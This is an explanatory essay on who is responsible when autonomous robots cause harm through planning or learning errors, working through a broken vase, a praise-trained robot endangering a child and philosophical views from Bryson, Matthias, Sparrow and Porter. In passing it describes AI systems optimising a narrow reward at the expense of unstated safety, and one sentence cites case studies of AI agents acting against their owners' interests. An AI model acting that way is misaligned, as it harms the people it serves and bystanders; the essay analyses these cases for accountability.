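# Keeping people responsible for robots' planning and learning errors

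## What planning and learning errors are, and who can prevent them

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, selects its own actions and carries them out without a person steering it. *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research institute Epoch AI, defines the term in much this way. The definition excludes most industrial robots now in service, which repeat a script or follow a remote operator. If a scripted welding arm hits a worker, someone wrote that movement into its program, whereas an autonomous robot may hit a worker with a movement that nobody ordered or knew was coming.

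Three parties could be held responsible for such harm. The manufacturer is whoever designs, trains, builds and updates the robot, even if several firms share the work. The owner has the robot and decides where it works and how to maintain it. The user (economists usually write "operator") directs or supervises it at the time. In a home, the owner and the user are often the same person, but the manufacturer can also temporarily be the user. This can happen with NEO, a humanoid home robot for which the American company 1X has taken pre-orders since October 2025. When NEO meets a chore it has not learned, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset steers it from the United States, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*.

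Home robots of this kind are at an early stage. Rivière and Denain judged in February 2026 that robots navigate well enough for commercial food delivery and warehouse transport, but that most household chores were still at the laboratory stage. In September 2026 the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids finished 56% of trials of tidying, towel folding and bed making in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model without its dataset of human behaviour. These are the company's own numbers, reported in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Robot vacuum cleaners are much older and simpler, and some of their accidents are on record.

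### From sensing to action

Suppose someone tells a household robot to fetch a cup from the kitchen. Its cameras and other sensors provide images, distances and the positions of its own joints. Software turns these into a model of the world, which describes the present scene and predicts what each action would change. For example, a household test in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) includes movable and fixed objects, relations such as "on top of" and "inside", and actions such as navigating, grasping and placing. The simulated robot's camera captures only part of the home at a time, so the planner has to allow for hidden objects and replan as new views come in.

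The robot also needs a goal, or a reward, which in practice is a formula that scores outcomes. Planning is then a search for the sequence of actions with the best score. Write s₀ for the present scene, a₁, a₂ and so on for the actions, f for the prediction rule and c for the cost of a scene. The search looks for the actions that minimise

C = c(s₁) + c(s₂) + … + c(s_H), where s₁ = f(s₀, a₁), s₂ = f(s₁, a₂), and so on for H steps.

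*ORD-WM* (2026), a system for robot manipulation, samples a batch of candidate action sequences and predicts where each would leave the objects. It scores each prediction by how far the predicted scene is from the desired one, counting only the parts of the scene relevant to the task. It then draws a new batch that resembles the candidates with the lowest scores. After several rounds, the robot executes only the first action of the best sequence, observes the scene again and repeats the search.

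Any part of this calculation can leave something out. The rule f may omit an object or predict its motion wrongly. The cost c may omit an object that f predicts correctly. The search may stop too few steps ahead or never sample the safe route. Designers also choose what the search runs over, and *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists raw actions, subgoals, poses and symbolic states among the options. A search over coarse steps takes less computing, but a single step such as "go to the kitchen" doesn't specify where the robot's elbow passes on the way.

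Searching is still slow, because the robot has to run its model many times before it moves. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) calls this a major bottleneck for real-time use. Many designers therefore replace part of the search with a policy, a rule for choosing an action from what the robot senses. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) contrasts older systems, which kept perception, planning and control in separate modules, with vision-language-action models, which learn to turn images and instructions into movements. One such model, Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), first produces the next step in words ("pick up the pillow") and then 50 motor commands that cover one second. It does not compare predicted outcomes as *ORD-WM* does. The company writes that the model often makes mistakes both in choosing the step and in moving.

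Robots can learn policies from several kinds of experience. In *Pixel*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people perform chores while wearing grippers fitted with sensors, then trained a wheeled humanoid to imitate the recordings. Its policies completed an average of 82% of the work across three tasks. Other robots learn by trial and error from a reward, and some keep learning after they are sold. Physical Intelligence says its robots can improve from verbal feedback, and NEO learns from sessions in which an employee steers it.

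### The vase

A household robot delivering a cup takes the short route to the kitchen, and its arm knocks a vase off a low table. The formula that governs the robot still counts the run as a success because the cup arrived on time.

This is a planning error, which is harm from a sequence of actions that the robot chose itself because its model, goal or search left something out. The broken vase is also a side effect, a change to the world that the task did not require and that people would object to. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) strongly influenced discussion of this problem in machine learning. It uses almost the same example, a robot that knocks over a vase of water while moving a box across a room, and argues that a goal which covers one aspect of the environment implicitly gives no weight to the others.

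Suppose the formula scores each plan only by the seconds until the cup arrives, with fewer being better. The route past the table takes 8 seconds and the route around it takes 11. The formula has no term for the vase, so breaking it does not change a plan's score, and the search returns the 8-second route every time. It would do so even if that route saved only a tenth of a second. Better prediction alone does not help, because the search would return the same route even if the robot's model predicted the vase's fall in perfect detail.

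The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the other "vases", such as an electrical socket the robot might short out or a wall it might damage. A general penalty for changing the environment avoids the need for a list but has difficulties of its own. People leave these things out of their requests because other people don't need to be told. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that a person who asks for a box to be moved wants this "subject to implicit safety constraints", such as not scratching the furniture or bumping into anyone. There is also some reason to think that unplanned changes will mostly be bad, since a living room, for example, is the way it is largely because somebody arranged it.

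A robot can also make errors because it lacks knowledge, even when its goal is sound. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes driverless cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The passengers wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars lacked the knowledge that a bird will move if a car edges forward. The developers later added it. The article also describes two accidents with robot vacuum cleaners. In Florida, one ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. In South Korea, another registered the hair of a woman asleep on the floor as dust and caught it.

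The manufacturer had the most ways to save the vase. It could have included fragile objects in the robot's model and goal, tested the robot in cluttered rooms, and made it slow down near anything it failed to identify. Saisubramanian and colleagues are right that nobody can anticipate every side effect at design time, but a maker may still have been able to anticipate a particular one. They report that the problem with hair emerged only once the product reached Asia. The company might well have caught it earlier if it had studied how people in its new market use their floors.

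The owner could have moved the vase or closed the room to the robot. Makers already rely on owners to take such precautions. In a robot-vacuum manual hosted by Manuals.online, the maker asks owners to clear vases and other fragile objects from the floor, though the stated reason is to protect the device. NEO's owners can mark rooms as off limits, but the robot then won't clean them. The user, who only asked for a cup, could have done the least. Users don't learn the robot's route by making a spoken request, and unless the manufacturer displays the plan in advance, their only safeguard is to watch the robot on its early runs and stop it if necessary.

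### The child

Over the following weeks the user praises the robot whenever the cup comes quickly. If the robot's software treats praise as reward, each update makes the behaviour that preceded the praise more likely. That includes speed and whatever went along with it, such as cutting corners and leaving less room around obstacles. No child is in the hall during those weeks, so nothing in the feedback marks a narrow gap as dangerous, and then one afternoon the robot passes too close to a child.

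This is a learning error, which means harm from behaviour that the robot learned from data or experience and that its makers did not intend. Here the user did not intend it either. Amodei and colleagues distinguish such errors from wrong goals, since a designer may have specified the right objective and still get bad behaviour from insufficient or poorly chosen training data. Their example is a robot that learns to clean in an office and then uses the same methods on a factory floor. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that human feedback can be biased, delayed or both. The user's praise for speed is biased because he rates only what he notices.

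The manufacturer could have set a minimum distance from people that no amount of praise would change. Such a limit, which holds whatever the task rewards, is called a constraint. The manufacturer could also have tested each update before the robot acted on it, and told users plainly what their praise would do. That explanation matters for judging the user, who supplied the feedback. He could have praised care as well as speed, but only if he knew that his praise was training the robot.

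The owner could have run the robot while the children were at school, switched learning off if the product allowed that, or noticed that the robot had been getting faster. Another manual on Manuals.online includes an instruction to keep children and pets at a safe distance while the vacuum is running. That is reasonable for a machine that cleans for an hour, but with a robot meant to help a family all day, it would make parents responsible for a precaution they could hardly keep up.

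Learning can also spread an error from one home to another. According to SMARTmania, each remote session improves the base model that NEO runs on. If a session taught the model a bad habit, the habit could appear in a second household where nobody had helped teach it, and only the manufacturer could see both homes.

### The wet stairs

In the third incident, the user sends the robot down freshly mopped stairs, although its instructions forbid wet surfaces, and it slips and falls. This is misuse, meaning harm that comes from using the robot in a way its instructions rule out. Real instructions set similar limits. For example, SoftBank Robotics' *handling the machine*, a help page for a cleaning robot, restricts the machine to dry floors.

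The user could have prevented this fall by waiting. The owner could also have barred the stairs in the robot's map and made sure that everyone in the house knew the rule. The manufacturer could have expected that some people would ignore the rule, and fitted a sensor for wet floors or made the robot refuse stairs it could not check. Manufacturers choose how much of this prevention to build in and how much to leave to owners, sometimes by setting a numerical threshold. In eufy's *Is the S1 robot safe to run on uneven surfaces*, a support page for a floor cleaner, the company says that six sensors detect drops of 11.5 cm or more, and recommends that owners draw no-go zones for lower steps.

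### Telling the causes apart

A robot can also do harm when its plan and training were sound. If a worn motor in the wrist gives out and the cup drops, the cause is a hardware fault. The manufacturer could have used a better part, and the owner could have kept up with maintenance. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) regards some failures of household robots as inevitable, whether from software crashes, degrading hardware or unpredictable interactions. It proposes that robots plan for these failures by weighing how likely a failing robot is to hit something and how bad the result would be. A robot that might topple would then take a wider path around a cot, so better planning could reduce the harm even from a hardware fault.

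Robotics engineers often use "planning error" more narrowly. *Guardian* (2025), a paper on detecting failed manipulation, uses the term when a robot breaks a task into the wrong steps, for instance by leaving one out or naming the wrong object. It calls a failure to complete a step an execution error. By these definitions, the broken vase involves no planning error, because "go to the kitchen, grasp the cup, come back" was the right list of steps. The wider sense suits questions of responsibility better, because a vase's owner cares about the damage, not about which steps the robot completed.

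The categories can overlap. If the rule that predicts how a vase will tip was learned from data that contained no vases, the accident is a planning error caused by a learning error. In such cases, it helps to ask what would have to change to prevent the harm from recurring. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) argues for recording causes because a failure rate alone does not show whether to improve the model or its connection to the particular robot. It also does not show whom to approach. In an early press trial, NEO nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. An onlooker would probably have blamed the robot's own judgement, but a person with a headset was controlling every movement. Fortune (2026) also noted this of the tasks in a *Wall Street Journal* reporter's test run. Without a record of who or what was in control, the near-fall would have been misclassified.

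### What "responsible" can mean

Saying that someone is responsible for the vase may mean one of three things. Moral responsibility concerns blame, and whether a person deserves it usually depends on what they knew and could control. Legal liability concerns who must compensate for the loss. The practical duty to prevent harm falls on whoever can do something about a danger beforehand and can reasonably be expected to.

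Showing that someone is responsible in one of these senses doesn't show that they are responsible in the others. The user who praised the robot for speed helped to cause the incident with the child, but it would be harsh to blame him if nobody had told him how praise affects the robot. The owner could have protected the vase most easily, by putting it on a shelf, yet a court might make the manufacturer pay. A company may owe compensation for an accident even if none of its engineers deserves blame.

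The law has two basic ways of assigning liability. Under negligence, a party is liable only if it took less care than the law requires, so the owner of the vase would have to show, for example, that the manufacturer skipped tests a careful company would have run. Under strict liability, a party is liable for the harm even if it was careful, so good testing is no defence, though the victim still has to show that the robot caused the damage. Economists who study robot accidents also distinguish malfunctions from design limitations, in which a robot meets a circumstance its design did not provide for.

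Negligence rules do not cover harm that occurs even though everyone took due care. Suppose the manufacturer tested the robot thoroughly, the owner cleared the room of everything that looked breakable, and the user kept an eye on the robot, but it still broke something. The victim bears that loss unless the law assigns it to someone else. Residual liability is the duty to bear the loss when every party took due care. Such cases may be rare enough to ignore with an ordinary tool, but they are to be expected with a robot that plans and learns. If Saisubramanian and colleagues are right that every model of a real environment is incomplete, some harm will occur even when people do all that anyone could ask of them.

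## The case for holding manufacturers, owners and users responsible

If a robot breaks a vase that nobody told it to break, people may still be responsible because they made the robot, bought it and sent it into the room. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson took this position in her 2010 book chapter *Robots Should Be Slaves*. She argued that people should not describe robots as persons or hold them legally or morally responsible for their actions.

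Bryson uses "slaves" to mean "servants you own", and she thinks a robot can be a servant without being a person. The word is still open to dispute. She grants that a slave is usually defined as a person, and people have associated slavery with racism and cruelty since the African slave trade. The title therefore suggests a victim, though her point is that there isn't one. She offers readers who dislike the metaphor another, in which the robot extends its owner's mind. Her argument about responsibility works equally well with either metaphor.

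### From design to blame

The argument begins with the premise that people either write a robot's goals into it or decide how it will acquire them. The engineers of the robot that carried the cup did both, writing its formula and choosing to let praise work as a reward. Bryson adds that robots would not exist without deliberate human decisions to create them.

Bryson applies the ordinary rule for tools to robots. If a tool causes damage, the operator is normally at fault, and the operator also gets the credit when the tool does good. If the tool malfunctioned because a company built it badly, the company may be at fault, and the operator can sue. Bryson sees no technological reason to expect moral agency from a mobile gun that selects its own actions when nobody expects it from a cash machine or a dishwasher.

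Bryson thinks planning and learning make the link between a person and the damage a robot does less direct but don't break it, even though no person chose the harmful movement. An autonomous robot has, by definition, its own motivations and way of making decisions, but people chose those motivations and designed the decision-making system. No step between an engineer's choice and the robot arm's movement introduces a new author who could take over the engineer's responsibility.

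Finally, she supposes that people did accept that a robot could be to blame, and compares this to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees, for being "bad apples". Some of the privates may have been culpable, but she places ultimate responsibility on the chain of command that created the conditions they worked in. She argues that the organisation's role is even clearer when the subordinate is a machine that people built and own.

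The rule for tools is the weakest part of this case because it fits a hammer better than a robot that plans. A person with a hammer directs each blow, while a user who asks a robot for a cup knows only what it will bring back. The more a robot plans for itself, the less its user controls and the more the outcome depends on whoever designed the planner. Bryson starts from the idea that responsibility follows from deciding what a robot does. Applied to a robot that plans, this idea still makes people responsible, but often the manufacturer rather than the operator, with whom her rule for tools would start.

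### The unstaffed station

Bryson uses an unstaffed railway station to illustrate how an organisation can escape responsibility. The station usually works well, and its machines may sell tickets in more languages than a small rural station could otherwise offer. But if a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi to the airport.

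She calls this a moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. The railway saves on wages and also owes its passengers less, because they can now expect only what a machine can do rather than what a reasonable employee could do. If a passenger misses a flight that such an employee could have helped them catch, the passenger bears the loss. The railway largely determines what the machine can do by deciding how much to spend on it, so the machine's limits are not just bad luck. A railway that had to pay for the taxi might well install a help line. Likewise, a manufacturer that could blame a broken vase on the robot's plan would have less reason to pay for tests in cluttered rooms.

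Bryson's ticket machine example is an illustration, not evidence, and the machine neither plans nor learns. The example also supports a broader claim than Bryson uses it for. Nobody at the station mistook the machine for a person or blamed it for the missed train. The railway's duty lapsed because no employee was there to perform it. So refusing to treat robots as persons would not be enough to prevent the hazard, and someone must also assign the duty to a particular party.

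People seem willing to blame machines. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020), participants rated AI systems and robots as moderately responsible for harmful actions, averaging 1.48, compared with 2.34 for humans. They also wanted to punish the machines (1.42, compared with 2.41 for humans), even though they considered the machines only slightly aware of their actions. They blamed autonomous machines more than supervised ones. *Who is responsible?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which participants blamed a robot portrayed as autonomous almost as much as the human involved, but a non-autonomous one only about as much as environmental factors.

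A company might therefore benefit from stressing how autonomous its robots are. But these studies measured opinions, and they don't show that any company has paid less for an accident because the public blamed its robot. Participants in the 2020 study also still held humans more responsible.

### Behaviour that nobody intended

*Robots Should Be Slaves* mentions that people may decide how a robot acquires its intelligence, but it does not discuss learning errors as such. Neither does Bryson's *A Proposal for the Humanoid Agent-builders League (HAL)* (2000), which suggests a professional code to stop makers from exploiting people's attachment to humanlike machines. In its closest statement, Bryson writes that the people who build and manage systems that serve society, such as sewage plants and automated credit checks, must ensure that those systems work properly and have fail-safe mechanisms.

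She is more direct in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2016). Some philosophers hold that we treat a being as free when its behaviour is too complex to explain in any other way. Bryson denies that a robot trained by trial and error meets this test, because she considers the principles of optimisation behind a trained network "well-understood and sufficient for moral clarity", even if nobody knows what each part of the network represents. In her view, unexpected effects that emerge while a complex system is running do not alter "the designers' responsibility to observe and account for such effects". She adds that courts take the same view, but cites no cases.

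This argument explicitly covers learning errors and implies the same for planning errors. It is more plausible than it first appears, because a manufacturer can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular accident. An engineer who knows how reward works can predict that a robot praised for speed will sacrifice anything the praise does not measure to become faster. She does not have to predict that it will pass too close to a child in a particular hallway.

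Bryson also compares robots with things that people control imperfectly, such as young children, animals and machinery. If a dog or a car kills a child, nobody holds its owner accountable for murder, but she thinks the owner can and should be accountable for negligence or manslaughter. Under this comparison, people are responsible for losing control rather than for the act itself. That limit is sensible, but it leaves open who is liable when the owner was not negligent, such as when a dog had a sound lead and fence.

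Bryson and Kime, in *Just an Artifact*, recommend guarding against machine errors with the precautions people already take against human error, such as auditing. For example, when a credit card company's software flags an unusual purchase, an employee phones the customer to check, and nobody is arrested on the basis of the software's flag alone. A home robot's decisions are harder to check this way, because its arm can reach a vase long before anyone could review the decision to move it. Its manufacturer has to do most of the checking before the robot is sold, or build in limits that apply while it moves.

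### The Principles of Robotics

In September 2010 two British public funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences to discuss robots. They drafted five rules, which the EPSRC published online in 2011 and which later appeared in a journal as *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016). Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are commands to robots. These rules are for the people who design, sell and use them:

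1. Designers should not make robots solely or mainly to kill or harm humans, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply, as far as practicable, with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should use processes that assure safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Their design should not deceive and exploit vulnerable users, and their machine nature should be transparent.
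5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

In their comments on the second rule, Boden and colleagues call robots "just tools", but they recognise that designers sometimes have to think ahead because a robot may learn and adapt its behaviour. Users may make it do things that its designers did not foresee, and an owner may have to supervise the user, for example when a parent buys a robot for a child. If a robot's actions break the law, one or more people are always legally and morally responsible. This divides responsibility more realistically than Bryson's rule for tools, because it gives each party a duty suited to what that party can do.

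The third rule regulates robots in the same way as household appliances and toys, with standards, safety marks and tests before sale. Bryson (2016) explains in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the drafters wanted to stop companies from avoiding liability by claiming that robots are unique. She thinks a robot's manufacturer should be exactly as responsible for its "working to specification" as the manufacturer of a car or a power tool.

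That standard would miss many planning errors. The robot that broke the vase worked to its specification, so the manufacturer would have to be responsible for the specification too. Bryson's remark about designers and unexpected effects suggests that she would accept this, but the comparison with power tools does not establish it, since a drill's specification rarely has to account for what is in the room where the drill is used.

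The fifth rule is about finding the person responsible for a robot. Britain keeps a register of who is responsible for each car but not for each dog or cat, and Boden and colleagues thought robots should be treated more like cars. They suggested a licence and a register, perhaps only for robots that roam outdoors or work in places such as schools and hospitals. Another option was a searchable online licence for every robot, naming its manufacturer and the person who acquired it. Bryson gives the example of finding an empty car smashed into your house. You can trace the car's owner through its number plate, and she wants robots' owners to be traceable too.

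There were practical as well as ethical reasons for writing the rules. According to Bryson, the organisers worried that the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and the government wanted to draw media attention away from people promoting fear of robots. Those concerns could easily have led to rules that were lenient on the industry, but the participants, not the officials, insisted that robots are not responsible parties and that users should not be deceived. They had all seen how eagerly people identify with machines, and feared that corporations and governments would exploit this by presenting robots as responsible for human lives.

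### Authorship and incentives

Bryson combines two arguments that are better kept separate. The first is that people should answer for what a robot does because they caused it to exist and to behave as it does. In a summary of her position, she writes, "Authorship yields responsibility." The second argument is about incentives. Precautions take money and effort, and people take more of them if they expect to pay for the harm. A robot has no money to lose and no reputation to protect, so making it liable would not prevent harm. The station example belongs to this second argument.

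The argument from authorship depends on disputed philosophical claims. Someone might object that a robot's behaviour after a year of learning in a family's home is no longer its manufacturer's work, or that the robot has become an agent in its own right. The argument from incentives does not depend on whether either objection is right.

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, disagrees with Bryson about agency. He counts behaviour as an action if it can be explained both by a mechanism and by reasons the agent could give. He imagines a housework robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When asked why, it says that its joints are beginning to rust and that its mechanic told it to avoid water until he can apply a rustproof coating. If the robot routinely answers like this, Hooker thinks its owner can rationally regard it as an agent, even if the owner could also predict its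 behaviour from its program.

Yet Hooker thinks ethics does better without the notion of responsibility, at least if being responsible implies that an agent could have chosen otherwise, so he does not ask people to decide how much blame such a robot deserves. On his account, what people call holding someone responsible is really a need to provide incentives, and designing those incentives well matters more than the metaphysics. His own example shows why people still need incentives, since the robot's joints will keep rusting until somebody pays for the coating, however good the robot's reasons are.

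The two arguments also support holding different people responsible. A manufacturer that has gone out of business is still the author of its robots' habits, but no penalty can now persuade it to correct them. Someone who buys a used robot had no part in designing or training it, so the argument from authorship gives little reason to hold him responsible. But he decides whether the robot works near the stairs and whether it gets its updates, and the argument from incentives gives a good reason to make him answer for those decisions.

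A robot that learns from rewards changes its behaviour after a penalty in training, but a court's fine affects it only if an engineer turns the fine into a training signal, and the engineer's employer needs a reason to pay for that work. The claim that only people can respond to liability is about how robots work now. It could become false if future robots understood the law and adjusted their conduct accordingly.

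Incentives are also not enough to make a rule fair. Suppose a neighbour's child visits a house that has a robot. The child's parents could prevent an accident by keeping the child at home, and a rule that left them to bear the cost of any injury would encourage them to do so. Most people would find that rule unjust, because the parents didn't bring the robot into the house and gain nothing from it. A defensible rule therefore needs another reason for choosing among the people who could prevent the harm. Authorship is one reason, and the benefit that manufacturers and owners get from the robot's work is another.

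With that addition, the argument from incentives can deal with the case the dog comparison left open, in which a manufacturer took every precaution it knew of. Blaming that manufacturer would be hard to justify, but making it pay may still be worthwhile, because a company that pays for accidents it cannot yet prevent has a reason to look for ways to prevent them. The strength of that reason depends on the liability rule and on what the other parties do.

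### Shared tasks and mixed duties

The philosopher Paula Boddington, commenting on the EPSRC principles, objected that a robot often works as part of a larger system of people and machines. It may then be hard to say what the robot contributed, and therefore whether the robot or another part of the system failed. A remote session with NEO, for example, already involves an employee, a shared base model and the owner who booked the session.

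Software provides more extreme cases. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes case studies in which AI agents acted against their owners' interests, sometimes at other people's request, and argues that responsibility becomes diffuse when agents trigger one another's behaviour. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns of autonomous systems with no human operator and no identifiable manufacturer, only a loose collective of programmers. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where no person can fairly be held responsible.

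Boden and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. They allow liability to be shared or transferred, for instance between a designer and a user who modified the robot, and point out that legal rules for dividing it already exist. The register is meant only to give an injured person somewhere to start. A physical robot is also harder to disown than a program, because somebody acquired it, charges it and lets it in. But that person may be the owner, who often has the least power to correct a planning error. A register would therefore need to lead to the manufacturer as well, and the robot would need to record who or what was in control at the time. Without such records, Boddington's objection remains a serious practical difficulty, even if the law allows liability to be divided.

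The philosopher Vincent Müller objected that the principles mix legal obligations with ethical ones, so readers cannot tell what the law already requires from what the drafters would like people to do. The objection has some merit. The text calls its own wording "semi-legal", and the comments on the fifth rule move within a few lines from legal responsibility to the claim that if a robot malfunctions and causes damage, "a human will be to blame". That claim is too strong if everyone took due care.

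In the drafters' defence, they offered the rules to inform debate and said they were not hard-and-fast laws. Legal liability can also be separated from moral blame while still holding manufacturers, owners and users responsible. The law could require a manufacturer to pay for harm caused by its robot's planning, whether or not anyone had done wrong, and people could reserve moral blame for those who skipped a test or ignored a warning.

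## The opposing views: nobody is responsible, or the robot is

Bryson's position depends on her claim that learning does not break the link between a robot's behaviour and the people behind it. Supporters of two rival views start by denying this. According to the first view, a machine that keeps learning takes away the knowledge and control that responsibility requires, so for some of the harm it does, nobody deserves blame. Supporters of the second would make the robot itself a legal person, with its own money to pay for the damage.

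### Matthias's argument from control

The first view takes its name from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts with how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. An operating manual passes control of a device from the manufacturer to the user by describing how the device behaves in normal use. Everyday objects have an unwritten manual. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is, because candles don't normally explode. Sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle across Mars during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, people don't blame the technician, and society bears the loss.

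He then considers robots that learn, and one of his examples is close to the accident with the child in the hall. Sony began selling a robot dog called AIBO in 1999, and Matthias imagines an advanced version that adjusts its own gait. It discovers that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the apartment and injures a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents did not ask for it.

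His argument runs as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between courses of action in the light of them.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer or the user meets this condition, because the machine's behaviour is fixed in advance and people can check it.
3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules of behaviour, in response to places and people its manufacturer has never seen.
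4. Inspection and supervision can't restore the lost control. Nobody can read off what a neural network has learned, and a user often knows less than the machine or reacts too slowly.
5. Some of the machine's actions are therefore ones that nobody controlled well enough to be responsible for, and holding anyone responsible for them is unjust.

Matthias supports the third and fourth premises by describing how programmers have lost control in stages. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every line and can find every mistake. With a neural network, she can only run tests and watch the output. If the network also learns by trial and error while in use, her tests go out of date, and if it controls a robot that moves around, she may not hear about a fault until much later. A machine that learns by trial and error also has to make mistakes. For example, the lifts in a ninety-floor tower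 have to try new patterns to detect that a week-long conference has changed the traffic to floor 34, and some of those trials will leave people waiting. Matthias thinks society will keep using such machines because fixed programs cannot do the same jobs, so he expects the responsibility gap to widen.

The third and fourth premises describe some robots well, though a manufacturer that tests a policy and then freezes it keeps more control than Matthias acknowledges. The argument's main problem is its first premise, which doesn't specify which facts a person has to know. Bryson would reply that knowing the kind of harm is enough. Matthias addresses a version of this reply in a footnote, where he writes that knowing that 97% of lifts work close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to decide who is responsible.

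That reasoning is too hasty. A lift company decides whether to sell lifts that will strand people at a certain rate, and the rate is what it needs to know to make that decision. It never decides whether to strand a particular executive on a particular afternoon. In another footnote, Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he calls this "a different point". For a manufacturer of home robots, that responsibility is most of what is at issue.

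The argument also does not cover many planning errors. The manufacturer wrote the formula that ignored the vase, and no later experience changed it. Matthias's premises apply to a planning error only if the robot learned the faulty part of its model or goal.

### Weapons, drivers and tools

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to war. He holds that people may fight a just war only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army about its limits, the officer who launched it did not choose the target, and punishing the weapon would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He and Matthias draw opposite practical conclusions from much the same premises. A responsibility gap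 that a company cites to excuse its home robot's errors could equally be a reason not to sell the robot.

Other philosophers attack the comparison between robots and tools. Karl Marx distinguished a tool, which a worker uses, from a machine, which takes over the worker's job and uses the tools itself. A driverless car is a machine in this sense, because its driving system replaces the driver and the rest of the car stays much the same. The American road-safety regulator reasoned similarly in February 2016, when it told Google that it would interpret "driver" in its vehicle standards as the self-driving system rather than anyone in the car.

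Learning makes the comparison with tools even harder to defend. One of the creators of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, said that his team had no idea what moves it would come up with. In the same year, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it and soon began posting racist messages. Microsoft first blamed users who had set out to abuse Tay, then apologised and said that the chatbot would return only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent.

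These examples show that "just tools" is a poor description of a learning machine, but not that nobody is responsible for one. In its apology, Microsoft treated the abuse as something it should have anticipated, even though no engineer could have predicted the individual messages. An employee isn't a tool either, and her employer can't predict everything she will do, but the law often makes the employer pay for harm she causes at work.

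### Does the decision to deploy count as control?

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, builds a theory of responsibility on this kind of relationship. She focuses on harm that nobody foresaw and nobody was negligent in failing to foresee. In one of her invented cases, a care home uses a robot that helps residents stand up and adapts its pressure and speed to each of them. A resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists.

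Porter concedes more to Matthias than Bryson does. She divides control into parts. The robot's movement came from human decisions, because the staff put the robot to work and the engineers determined how it would do that work. But the movement did not respond to anyone's reasons, since no engineer or carer would treat a noisy lawnmower as a reason to pull harder. Someone might have had the power to stop the robot but not the time. So at the moment of injury, people lacked both knowledge and useful control.

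Porter denies that a gap follows. She thinks responsibility goes back to the decision to delegate the task, which people make at three levels: developers set the robot's limits, regulators approve it, and a user hands it the job. People who delegate authorise the robot to act in their place, so Porter attributes the harm to them as if they had caused it personally. The authorisation matters because starting something is not enough to make a person responsible for all that follows. For example, someone who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder.

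People reason the same way about a drunk driver. He may have little control when he crashes, but they hold him responsible because he chose to drink. The comparison is imperfect, since drinking before driving is already wrong and selling a well-tested robot is not. Porter can accept this difference because she separates attributing a harm to someone from blaming them for it. Attributing the harm to the care home and the manufacturer only means that it is fair to ask them to justify their decisions. Matthias could accept that and still insist that nobody deserves blame for Tom's injuries.

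The real disagreement is over her strict test for blame. To escape blame, the people who delegated must have taken due care, considered how fairly the risk falls as well as how large it is, and had a purpose good enough to justify exposing others to it. Another of her characters, Jacinta, takes a self-driving car to the supermarket, and it injures a child who runs into the road. Under this test, she probably deserves blame even if she was not careless, because her convenience does not justify the risk.

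This goes too far, because people already drive themselves to supermarkets for convenience, and few would blame a careful driver for an accident she couldn't avoid. If the self-driving car drives more safely than Jacinta, it would be odd to blame her for choosing it. Porter answers that harm from a machine beyond human control is a new kind of harm, and that a fault may recur in every machine of the same type. The second answer is a good reason to blame a manufacturer, which can see the pattern across all its machines, but a much weaker reason to blame one passenger.

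People who decide to deploy an unpredictable machine have some control over the risk of an accident, but not over the particular accident that happens. A manufacturer controls how much it tests a robot, where it allows the robot to work and when it withdraws it. That control is enough to make the manufacturer answerable for those decisions, but it doesn't mean the manufacturer deserves blame whenever the risk leads to an injury.

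At some manufacturers, no one person made the decision, and Goetze, in *Mind the Gap*, names this dilution of agency within large design teams as another cause of the problem. Each of a hundred engineers may have contributed too little to deserve much blame. That makes it hard to punish individuals, but not to make the company pay.

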